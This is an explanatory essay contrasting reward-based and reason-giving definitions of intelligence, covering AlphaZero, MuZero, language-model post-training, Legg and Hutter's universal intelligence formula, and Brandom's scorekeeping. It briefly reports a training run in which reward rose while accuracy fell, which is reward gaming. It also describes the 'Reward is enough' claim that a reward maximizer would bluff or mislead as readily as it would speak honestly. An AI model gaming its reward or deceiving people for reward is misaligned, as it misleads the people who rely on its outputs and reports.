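# How reinforcement-learning agents and language models rank when intelligence means maximizing reward or giving reasons

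## AlphaZero, MuZero and language models, and two ways to score them

A reinforcement-learning agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, such as a point for winning a game of chess. A large language model is an AI system that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, and further training enables it to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. People call both intelligent, though researchers have never agreed on what the word means. One tradition measures intelligence by the reward a system can obtain, and another by the ability to give reasons for a claim and answer for it. The same systems can rank differently under these two definitions.

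### Learning from reward

Suppose a program moves a marker along a row of five squares. At each step it receives the number of the marker's square (the observation) and chooses left or right (the action). It gets a reward of 1 for reaching square five, which ends the round, and 0 for every other step. The program's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. Its environment is whatever receives the actions and returns observations and rewards, here the row of squares and the scoring rule.

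At first the policy chooses each move at random. The marker eventually reaches square five, and the learning procedure then makes the moves that led there slightly more probable. After enough rounds the policy is to go right from every square, although nobody labelled "right" as the correct answer.

Rewards can be delayed. The first step away from square one, for example, earns nothing immediately. Many methods therefore also learn a value for each situation, an estimate of the reward still to come. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, then for a marker that always goes right, square four is worth 1, square three 0.9, square two 0.81 and square one about 0.73. With these estimates, a program can tell a good step from a bad one without playing the round to its end.

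The procedure fails if the row is long enough. With a thousand squares and a limit of two thousand steps per round, a coin-tossing program will practically never reach the end, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from.

### AlphaZero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol by four games to one. A game of Go lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each, so no computer can search every continuation (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). AlphaGo first learned to pick plausible moves by imitating about 30 million moves by strong human players. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues,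 2017) gives the details, and the journal version is *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

AlphaZero has two working parts. One is a neural network, a large adjustable formula whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. It takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible move, together with a single number estimating how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The other part is a tree search, which looks ahead. (The pairing is old. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the combination of a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.)

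In training, the program runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play through a tree of possible continuations. At each point it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that few simulations have tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it gets the network's estimate of the outcome and credits that estimate to every move along the line. The more simulations have gone through a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

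The program starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game in this way. Training on the finished games adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's predicted outcome and the actual one, and to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Because the search looks ahead, it plays better than the network alone. As the network gets better at predicting the search's results, the next search starts from better predictions, so each improves the other.

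Training AlphaZero to play chess took nine hours and 44 million games on about five thousand of Google's specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

Two facts about AlphaZero's set-up matter for any claim that it was a *general* intelligence. First, its makers supplied the rules of each game. The search used the rules to work out which position a move leads to, when a game is over and who has won. The rules also determined the shape of the network, which has 4,672 possible moves to choose from in chess and 362 in Go. Second, Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings throughout, but they trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network that beat Stockfish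 has no output for placing a stone on a Go board.

### MuZero

MuZero removed most of the dependence on supplied rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations into an internal state, which is an array of numbers. The dynamics function takes an internal state and a candidate move, and computes the next internal state and the expected reward. The prediction function computes move probabilities and a value from an internal state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board. MuZero then searches through internal states instead of real positions.

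Training unrolls this model five steps ahead and compares its forecasts with the actual rewards, the moves the search favoured and the results that followed. An internal state only has to support these three forecasts. It doesn't have to resemble a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

People usually say that MuZero plays without knowing the rules, and this is very nearly right. Inside the search, it has no list of legal moves and no signal that a game has ended. But the environment supplies the legal moves at the real position where each search starts. With only this information, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

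Because MuZero didn't need to be given the rules, it could also play video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested it on a standard set of 57 Atari games, with screen images as observations, joystick moves as actions and points as reward. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored zero, against 4,753 points for the human. That game is known for requiring a long run of correct moves before the first point, which makes it a version of the thousand-square row. Here too, each game had its own training run on its own chips, so the 57 results come from 57 sets of weights.

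Both programs are now history, and their influence is partly disputed. Dean credits the MuZero approach with gains of about 4% in video compression at YouTube and in the allocation of memory on chips, and counts several specialised programs, for chip layout, sorting routines and olympiad mathematics, as successors to AlphaGo. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who leads Google DeepMind, also includes AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, but Dean thinks it shares little with AlphaGo beyond the name. They agree on AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements, and Hassabis adds that the latest Gemini models use some of the same techniques. Research on reinforcement learning and research on language models have therefore partly merged. A purer version of the older approach continues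 at Ineffable Intelligence, which AlphaZero's lead author, David Silver, founded after leaving DeepMind. The company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding.

### How a language model is made

A language model is also a neural network, but it is first trained to predict text. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", it should put most of the probability on "be". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, as repeating this exercise over a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly but does not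 reliably follow instructions.

Several further stages of training make the model usable. Developers first train it on example prompts with good responses, which teaches it the form of a conversation. They then use human feedback. People rank different responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In the best-known method, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its score serves as the reward. Other methods adjust the model directly from the rankings, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) classes these as separate from reinforcement learning.

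The stage closest to AlphaZero uses tasks that a program can check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, contrasts the learned judge of human preferences with a judge that is a program, such as a unit test or an exact match with a known answer. The terms from the row-of-squares example still apply. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities are its policy. In one common recipe, the model writes, say, eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in better-than-average solutions and lowers it for the tokens in the rest.

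If all eight are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) accordingly find in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. AlphaZero, by contrast, began with random moves, and most of its games still had a winner. Before reinforcement learning, a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of which consists of people explaining and justifying things.

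Mathematics and programming suit this method because their answers are checkable. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes recent work in which researchers break the quality of a response into explicit criteria, have another language model assess each one and combine the results into a reward. That reward is only as good as the model doing the assessing. Even when a program is the judge, reward can rise while accuracy falls, as happened over 1,302 steps in one of Verma's runs.

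Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. People who reason this way overlook the later stages of training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The same applies to game-playing agents: we can't learn much about how AlphaZero's network tells a strong position from a weak one just by knowing that its training rewarded wins.

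### From model to agent

On its own, a trained language model can only turn text into more text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and a way to act. If the job is to repair a faulty program, for example, the harness gives the model a description of the fault and a list of available commands. The model writes a command, perhaps to open a file, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then writes the next command, and this loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or a limit on time or money is reached. On longer jobs, the harness also stores notes and feeds them back when the text has grown too long for the model to process at once.

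This gives the model actions and observations in the same sense that AlphaZero has them, but typically no reward. The weights are fixed by this point, so nothing the agent does changes them.

AlphaZero's tree search is a similar wrapper. It is ordinary hand-written software around a network that plays worse without it. How much the search helps varies by game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches made MuZero far stronger at Go, but that it played Atari games well with hardly any search. For either kind of system, therefore, a score measures the network together with the software around it.

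### Two criteria

Under the reward criterion, a system is intelligent to the degree that it obtains reward. Reward in one environment is enough on a narrow reading, while the universal reading considers reward across a very wide range of environments.

According to the normative criterion, general intelligence means giving and asking for reasons and being answerable for what one claims. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others may challenge, and a system that nobody can hold to its assertions lacks general intelligence, whatever else it can do.

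The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed the universal reading and turned it into a formula. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) require only that an agent produce output and receive input that includes a reward, and they place no restriction on how it works inside. In principle, an agent that never uses words could get the highest score. The normative criterion derives from the work of the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who were writing about human thought and language.

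Arguments about which system is smarter often conflate skill at one task, breadth across tasks and the ability to justify one's actions. In people these tend to occur together, so a test of one can stand in for a test of another. Legg and Hutter warn that this substitution doesn't work for machines. A computer might earn a respectable IQ score with a handful of algorithms written for IQ questions and be almost useless at anything else. AlphaZero's chess network is an extreme case of skill without breadth. Breadth, or generality, is the range of different and unfamiliar tasks a system can do, and only testing can establish it. Tests also need care, because a system may succeed on a familiar version of a task and fail when someone changes a trivial detail.

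Even in people, skill and the ability to justify it don't always go together. A grandmaster may find the right move without being able to say why it is right, while a coach who can explain it perfectly may lose to the grandmaster every time. To find out why AlphaZero moved a knight, we can consult only its probabilities, its forecast of the result and the lines it searched. A language model will answer the same question with a fluent paragraph. Philosophers disagree about whether the model has then given a reason or only produced the kind of text people write when they give reasons.

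## Intelligence as reward maximization

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent must somehow be told what the goal is, but using language would exclude every agent without it. Legg and Hutter instead use a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. This generalizes a method used in dog training, where a trainer can't explain a trick to the dog but can give it a treat whenever it does the trick. Whoever designs the environment decides what the agent is rewarded for, so the same signal can stand for winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding food.

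One attraction of this approach is that nobody has to decide whether a system has a mind before scoring it. The best-known alternative is Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. The result depends heavily on the judges. Legg and Hutter recall that at least one human has failed, with a judge explaining that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. Definitions that rely on knowledge could count a library as intelligent, even though it can't use the knowledge it contains.

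The words "wide range" matter as much as "goals". If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter compress all this into one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, represented by its policy, which gives the probability of each action based on everything that has happened so far. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward in response. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the agent's result there. The sign Σ means that the weighted results are added up over a very large set of environments. The total,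 Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment belongs to the set if a computer program can calculate its probabilities and the total reward it gives never exceeds 1, over however many steps. Its outcomes can still be random, like coin tosses.

The limit on total reward removes the need for a separate rule about how much to value early rewards over later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another experiments for 80 steps, earning 0.2 a step, then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 steps the experimenter leads by 936 to about 900. Researchers usually decide such cases by shrinking each reward according to its delay, as in the row of five squares. But if rewards shrink by 5% a step, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require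 looking further. So Legg and Hutter make the timing of rewards part of each environment. One environment might give 1/2 for success at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, for a total of no more than 1. The limit also prevents an environment that would otherwise give millions in reward from outweighing all the others.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

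Some environments have to count for more than others, because the set is infinite and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a formula with fourth powers also yields those four numbers and then gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already favour people who look for simple patterns. Like someone taking the test, an agent that has seen only part of its environment has to choose among hypotheses that fit what it has seen.

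The razor can fail in a particular case. A stranger might point to ten-dollar notes one at a time and let you keep each one if you say "yes". After twelve notes, the sensible answer is still "yes", even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it a thirteenth time. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Because the formula averages over so many environments, such luck adds very little to a score.

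### A chess specialist and an all-rounder

In an example with only three environments, two are simple games, with complexities of 2 and 3, and the third is chess, with a complexity of 20. One agent plays perfect chess but does badly at both simple games, while another is fairly good at the simple games but hopeless at chess.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
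|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simple game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second simple game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.0375 | 0.225 |

The all-rounder scores six times as much as the specialist. Perfect chess adds about a millionth to the specialist's total, and even that is too high, because nobody could fit the rules of chess into 20 bits of any ordinary programming language. If the rules took 500 bits, the weight on chess would have 150 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

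Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, which they rank below a very basic learner. This learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess, but it ranks higher because it could exploit some regularity in a great many environments.

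Memory and foresight raise the score further. In one toy environment, the agent earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time, so it has to remember its previous action. In another, modeled on a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger reward sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb.

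AlphaZero's trained chess network ranks as Deep Blue does. On the narrow reading, with chess as the environment, it belongs near the top because of its match against Stockfish. On the universal reading, it ranks below a table of past rewards because it can only play chess. The same is true of each of MuZero's Atari networks.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the maximum score. It starts with every environment in the set as a candidate and gives simpler ones more weight. As observations come in, it drops the candidates that no longer fit. It then calculates the expected future reward of each possible action, averaged over the remaining candidates, and takes the action with the highest.

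Suppose only two candidate environments remain. In one, with weight 1/4, pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.6 and the right button gives none. In the other, with weight 1/8, the right button gives a reward of 0.9 and the left gives none. Looking one step ahead, left is worth 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15 and right is worth 0.9 × 1/8, or about 0.11, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, only the second candidate still fits, and AIXI switches to the right button.

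AIXI's first place is not independent evidence that the formula is correct, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from earlier work that Hutter had built around AIXI. Nobody can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced a practical estimate of Υ, the AIQ test, which uses a sample of programs as environments.

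### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language, or in the theory's terms on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine can reverse a ranking, even when it changes complexity by only one bit. The change is limited because we can move from one machine to another by putting a translator of fixed length in front of every program, so no complexity rises by more than the length of the translator.

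We could invent a language in which the single digit 1 means "chess" and every other program is the same as before with a 0 in front. Chess now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2. The complexities of the two simple games rise to 3 and 4, so their weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist now scores about 0.52 and the all-rounder about 0.11, although neither plays any differently.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how far such reversals can go. For any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment far more weight than all others combined. On that machine, the chosen policy scores as close to the maximum as one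 likes. A version of AIXI that relies on the same machine will also follow the policy, however foolish it is, and may come close to the minimum score on an ordinary machine. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

A defender of the measure could object that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can reorder agents, and they suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice to make little difference to highly capable agents. A stricter rule would require any two machines to be able to imitate each other with short programs. The chess language breaks this rule because, although it can imitate the original language with one extra digit, the original needs a 20-bit description of chess to imitate it.

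That rule still requires choosing a starting machine that all the others must resemble, and Leike and Hutter point out that this choice raises the same problem again. They also describe a serious but failed attempt to identify the most natural machines. There may therefore be no objective way to rank two broadly capable agents whose scores are close. The verdict on AlphaZero is much safer, because overturning it would require building something like chess into the language.

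### The weight on simple environments

Even on an unrigged machine, the score depends mostly on environments that tiny programs can describe. A description of a hospital's work would be enormously long, so an agent could run the hospital superbly and add almost nothing to its score, while a slight edge at a toy game would add a lot. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simple hypotheses may be a good basis for prediction, but it doesn't follow that simple tasks are the best test of an agent.

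Defenders reply, first, that any weighting of infinitely many environments with a finite total must give most of them almost no weight, so an objector has to propose a better way to decide which environments get more. Environments with little individual weight can also add up to a substantial amount. For example, an agent that mastered 100,000 different games of complexity 20 would add nearly 0.1 to its score.

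A simple environment can be hard. The rules of Go are short, but it took decades of research to produce a program that plays it well. Legg and Hutter also point out that a complex environment can be easy. Their example is an immensely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

Legg and Hutter also suggest measuring complexity relative to background information, such as Wikipedia, if the score is meant to reflect knowledge of the world. A program could then specify chess by pointing to the right article, and chess would gain a great deal of weight. But the score would no longer be independent of human culture, and that independence was one of the formula's main attractions. The adjustment would also tend to favour language models, which learn from this sort of text, over AlphaZero, which learned from none.

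A more drastic remedy is to drop the weighted sum. The mathematician Samuel Alexander has explored comparing two agents by a kind of election, in which each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent gets more reward in it.

### Software without a body

The formula describes an agent as a rule for turning histories into actions, and leaves out the machine that carries out the rule. The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett objects that software's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it, so claims about the intelligence of software in itself have no objective basis. He calls the mistake computational dualism, after the doctrine that mind and body are separate substances. For example, given the same time per move, the same AlphaZero program would examine far fewer positions on a cheap phone than it did on Google's chips, and would play worse.

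Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The agent in their measure, π, can also be any system, even a human pressing buttons, so we can treat a program, its chips and its robot body as one agent and score the whole.

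In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) draw the boundary differently, counting only the decision-making part as the agent and its body as part of the environment. But their agent has limited memory and must act in real time, so a lion can attack while the agent is still deciding whether to flee. In the 2007 formula, agent and environment take turns, so a slow program can score as well as a fast one. Requiring the agent to act in real time meets much of Bennett's objection, but it also makes every score specific to the hardware the agent runs on.

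### "Reward is enough"

Silver wrote *Reward is enough* with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximizing reward. Their version of the reward criterion uses a single, sufficiently rich environment instead of a sum over all environments, so it needs no weighting.

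The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to store them and remember where they are. It also needs enough social skill to mislead rivals about their location. The choice of reward may matter surprisingly little. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected would do better if it could navigate to beaches, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help, and better still if it could set up a pebble-collecting company.

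Silver and colleagues claim that an agent would learn grammar without being rewarded for it, if it needed grammar to get something else. This is stronger than the claim that rewards can produce any ability, which is trivial because a designer could reward an agent for each grammatical sentence.

"Reward Is Enough" treats social skill as a special case of coping with an environment. Other agents are part of that environment, and an agent that can anticipate and influence them will usually collect more reward. Game theorists often look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A reward maximizer may do better than its equilibrium strategy would, because it can exploit other players' mistakes.

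Language is a way of influencing others. An animal that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can give complicated instructions for growing food will eat better. Salespeople learn which words produce sales, and politicians learn which words produce votes. Silver and colleagues doubt that predicting text alone could produce all these abilities, because people use language for a purpose, in particular surroundings, and often about things no existing text covers, such as a new disease. On their account, an honest warning and a successful bluff are equally good uses of language if they bring the same reward.

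Part of this claim is true almost by definition: any agent that maximizes reward in an environment must have whatever abilities that requires. The further conjecture, that agents which learn by trial and error will manage this in practice, is less certain. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how much experience it would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments. MuZero, for example, scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

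Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from Go. Researchers used to treat openings, tactics, the shapes that stones form and endgames as separate problems, and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together from only the results of its games. Silver and colleagues admit that such examples are far narrower than the world an animal faces. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called their thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and said they repeated assertions instead of giving specific evidence. That criticism is unfair to the Go example but reasonable about language, since Silver and colleagues describe no agent that learned a human language by pursuing some other reward. Course slides from McGill University present their article as a thought experiment, which seems about right.

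### Sutton against language models

Sutton has since become one of the best-known critics of language models, arguing that they lack what the reward criterion requires. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a system is intelligent if it can achieve goals, and that without goals it merely behaves. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this "doesn't change the world", because the text that arrives is the same whether or not the model predicts it. He argued that without a goal, nothing makes one response better than another, so a language model in ordinary use gets no indication of what it should have said.

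Sutton also denied that language models have a model of the world. He argued that they can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. Patel objected that a model can forecast a user's likely response when asked. Sutton didn't accept that as a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not change if the forecast turns out wrong.

The argument about goals is a strong criticism of pretraining, but it is much weaker against the language models that people actually use, because their developers also train them with rewards. When a checker rewards correct solutions, the model's tokens are actions that affect its reward. Patel made this point about a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he likened this to planning with known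 rules and said that an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world responds to it. AlphaZero, like the mathematical models, would then count as planning with known rules, because its makers gave it the rules of chess.

In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen and founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Silver's new company is taking a similar reinforcement-learning approach, according to 钟 (2026) in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*.

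By 2026 Sutton was putting more weight on another complaint, that language models stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says of models in use that "the weights never change". Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so no training run can prepare a system for everything it will meet. It has to keep learning wherever it is. Sutton still credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the episode's summary. Sutton also calls them both a positive and a negative example of "the bitter lesson". Sutton's 2019 essay of that name argues that methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Language models scaled enormously, but on human text, which is finite.

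In the same conversation, Sutton said that AI research had produced no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero seems to be one, since it learned a dynamics function and searched with it. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered itself, such as taking a flight to another city, rather than predictions of the next moment. MuZero's model advances one move at a time, so the narrower claim may still hold.

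In a talk at Tsinghua University in Beijing on December 3, 2026, Sutton called language models "learned machines" rather than "learning machines" and defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour (黄, 2026, *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮*). The definition in the 2025 interview had mentioned only goals. If adapting means changing one's weights, the new definition excludes both a language model whose developers have finished training it and the AlphaZero that beat Stockfish, whose training ended before the match. Legg and Hutter's formula has no such condition. Its policies take the whole history of observations and rewards as input, so an agent with fixed weights still gets credit for adapting if what it has just seen leads it to act differently and earn more reward.

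## Intelligence as giving and asking for reasons

The normative criterion grew out of a remark about knowledge in Wilfrid Sellars's 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. Sellars wrote that when we call someone's state of mind knowledge, we are placing it in the space of reasons, "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically.

Two passengers correctly believe that the last train leaves at 11:40, but one has read the timetable and the other has guessed. Both will catch the train, so both would receive the same reward for getting home. But only the passenger who read the timetable knows when the train leaves, because only she is entitled to say so. The philosopher John McDowell explains in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* that she doesn't have to say it, as long as she would be entitled to if she did.

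Sellars meant the space of reasons to cover thought in general. He included states that aren't knowledge, such as thinking of a celestial city or having something look red to you. McDowell connects the space of reasons with explaining things by showing that they make sense. We explain why a passenger ran this way when we cite what she believed and wanted, whereas we explain why a stone fell by citing a law of nature. Sellars thought it a radical mistake to suppose that facts about knowledge and thought could be translated without loss into facts about sensations or behaviour.

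Language is central to this picture. Sellars denied that anyone is aware of facts or kinds of things before learning a language, though we tend to imagine that small children already notice them and then learn words as labels. To explain where our idea of private thoughts comes from, he told a story about imaginary ancestors who could discuss public objects and one another's speech but had no words for anything inner. One of them, Jones, explains people's behaviour by supposing that something like speech goes on inside them. On this account, we understand a private thought on the model of a public claim. McDowell admits that the story doesn't by itself prove that only speakers can have thoughts.

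### Asserting as a move in a game

Robert Brandom, a colleague of Sellars at the University of Pittsburgh, developed these ideas into a detailed account of what people do when they make claims. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, he compares asserting something to castling in chess or making a bid. Each is a move that the rules allow in some circumstances and forbid in others. Unlike the other moves, an assertion can be a reason for further assertions and can need reasons itself.

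Asserting something creates a commitment. Someone who says "The swatch is red" ought also to accept that the swatch is coloured. Brandom imagines that each player has a box of sentences, and that putting one sentence in the box obliges the player to put in others. Players who fail to add them, as people often do when they haven't thought something through, are still in the game, but the obligation has to exist. A person may hold an isolated belief from which nothing follows (Brandom's example is the belief that cows look goofy), but if all the sentences in the box were like that, we would have no grounds for calling them beliefs.

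A speaker also needs entitlement, a right to the commitment. By asserting something, the speaker accepts that others may, at least in some circumstances, ask what justifies it. The answer consists of more assertions, which others can also challenge.

Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. This definition allows for people contradicting themselves. Someone who says that a swatch is red all over and later that it is green all over has taken on both commitments, but can't be entitled to both.

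Brandom distinguishes three ways in which one claim can follow from another. Some inferences, like the one from "red" to "coloured", pass on commitment. Others pass on only entitlement. Dark clouds may entitle you to say that it will rain, but they don't oblige you to say so. The strictest inferences depend on incompatibility. "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because everything incompatible with its being red is also incompatible with its being vermilion.

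To follow a conversation, participants have to keep track of all this, an activity Brandom calls scorekeeping. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, he says that the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to others and acknowledge as their own. Each participant keeps a separate score, and these scores may differ, with no official one to consult.

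### Five moves and the score

Suppose Ana and Ben are looking at a swatch of cloth in a shop. The table shows the score as Ben keeps it.

| Move | Ana's commitments | Ana's entitlement | Ben's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana says that the swatch is red | It is red, so it is coloured and not green | Yes, for now | None |
| 2. Ben asks how she can tell | Unchanged | In question | None |
| 3. Ana answers that it looks red and the light is normal | As before, and also: it looks red, and the light is normal | Restored | None |
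| 4. Ben says that the lamp above it is red | Unchanged | Only to the claim that it looks red | The lamp is red, so the light isn't normal |
| 5. Ana agrees, and takes back what she said about the swatch's colour and the light | It looks red, and the lamp is red | Yes, to both | Unchanged |

The fourth move shows why one kind of score isn't enough. Ana is still committed to the claim that the swatch is red, but on Ben's scorecard she has lost her right to make it. If she doubted what Ben said about the lamp, she could keep a different score until one of them checked. When she withdraws her claim, she also gives up its consequences, so she no longer has to deny that the swatch is green.

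The swatch may have been red all along, in which case Ana made a true claim, lost her entitlement to it and withdrew it, all without breaking any rule. Brandom wants the account to allow for this, because otherwise truth would be whatever the players let one another say. He compares "The swatch is red" with "I am entitled to claim that the swatch is red". If rational beings had never evolved, the swatch could still be red, but no one would be entitled to say so. Since this possibility rules out the second claim but not the first, the two differ in meaning, even though the players make all the rules of the game.

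Scorekeeping also distinguishes an honest warning from a successful bluff, which Silver and colleagues rank equally if they earn the same reward. On Brandom's account, both speakers take on the same commitment, but the bluffer is not entitled to it and will have no reason to give if asked.

Another argument for connecting reasons with *general* intelligence is that a claim can be used outside the task that prompted it. Once Ana accepts that the lamp is red, she can use that fact to choose cloth, explain a strange photograph or tell the shopkeeper which bulb to replace. A policy trained on one reward can't be used this way unless something else can extract what it has learned and apply it to other tasks. People can also use claims that others have established, so each person can reason from far more than they could find out alone.

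### Parrots and thermometers

A parrot could learn to squawk "The swatch is red" whenever someone shows it a red swatch. It might be more reliable than Ana, who was fooled by a coloured lamp. But Brandom denies that the parrot has asserted anything. It doesn't know what the sentence would commit it to, for example that the swatch is coloured and isn't green, so it hasn't committed itself to anything.

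A thermometer that displays "20°C" is in the same position. The reading is useful because we can infer from it that water won't freeze in the room and that we don't need a coat, but the thermometer only displays a number. If it is broken, we stop relying on it, but we don't blame it for making a claim without good reason.

Brandom calls the ability to grasp and use concepts sapience, and contrasts it with sentience, which we share with many animals. *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom, 2018) arranges concept use in layers, with labelling at the bottom. Labelling is just sorting, as a machine might drop red and green pebbles into different bins. Describing is on a higher layer, and above that are abilities such as using a claim as part of a longer one. For example, a child can say "If it's red, it's not mine" without claiming that it is red.

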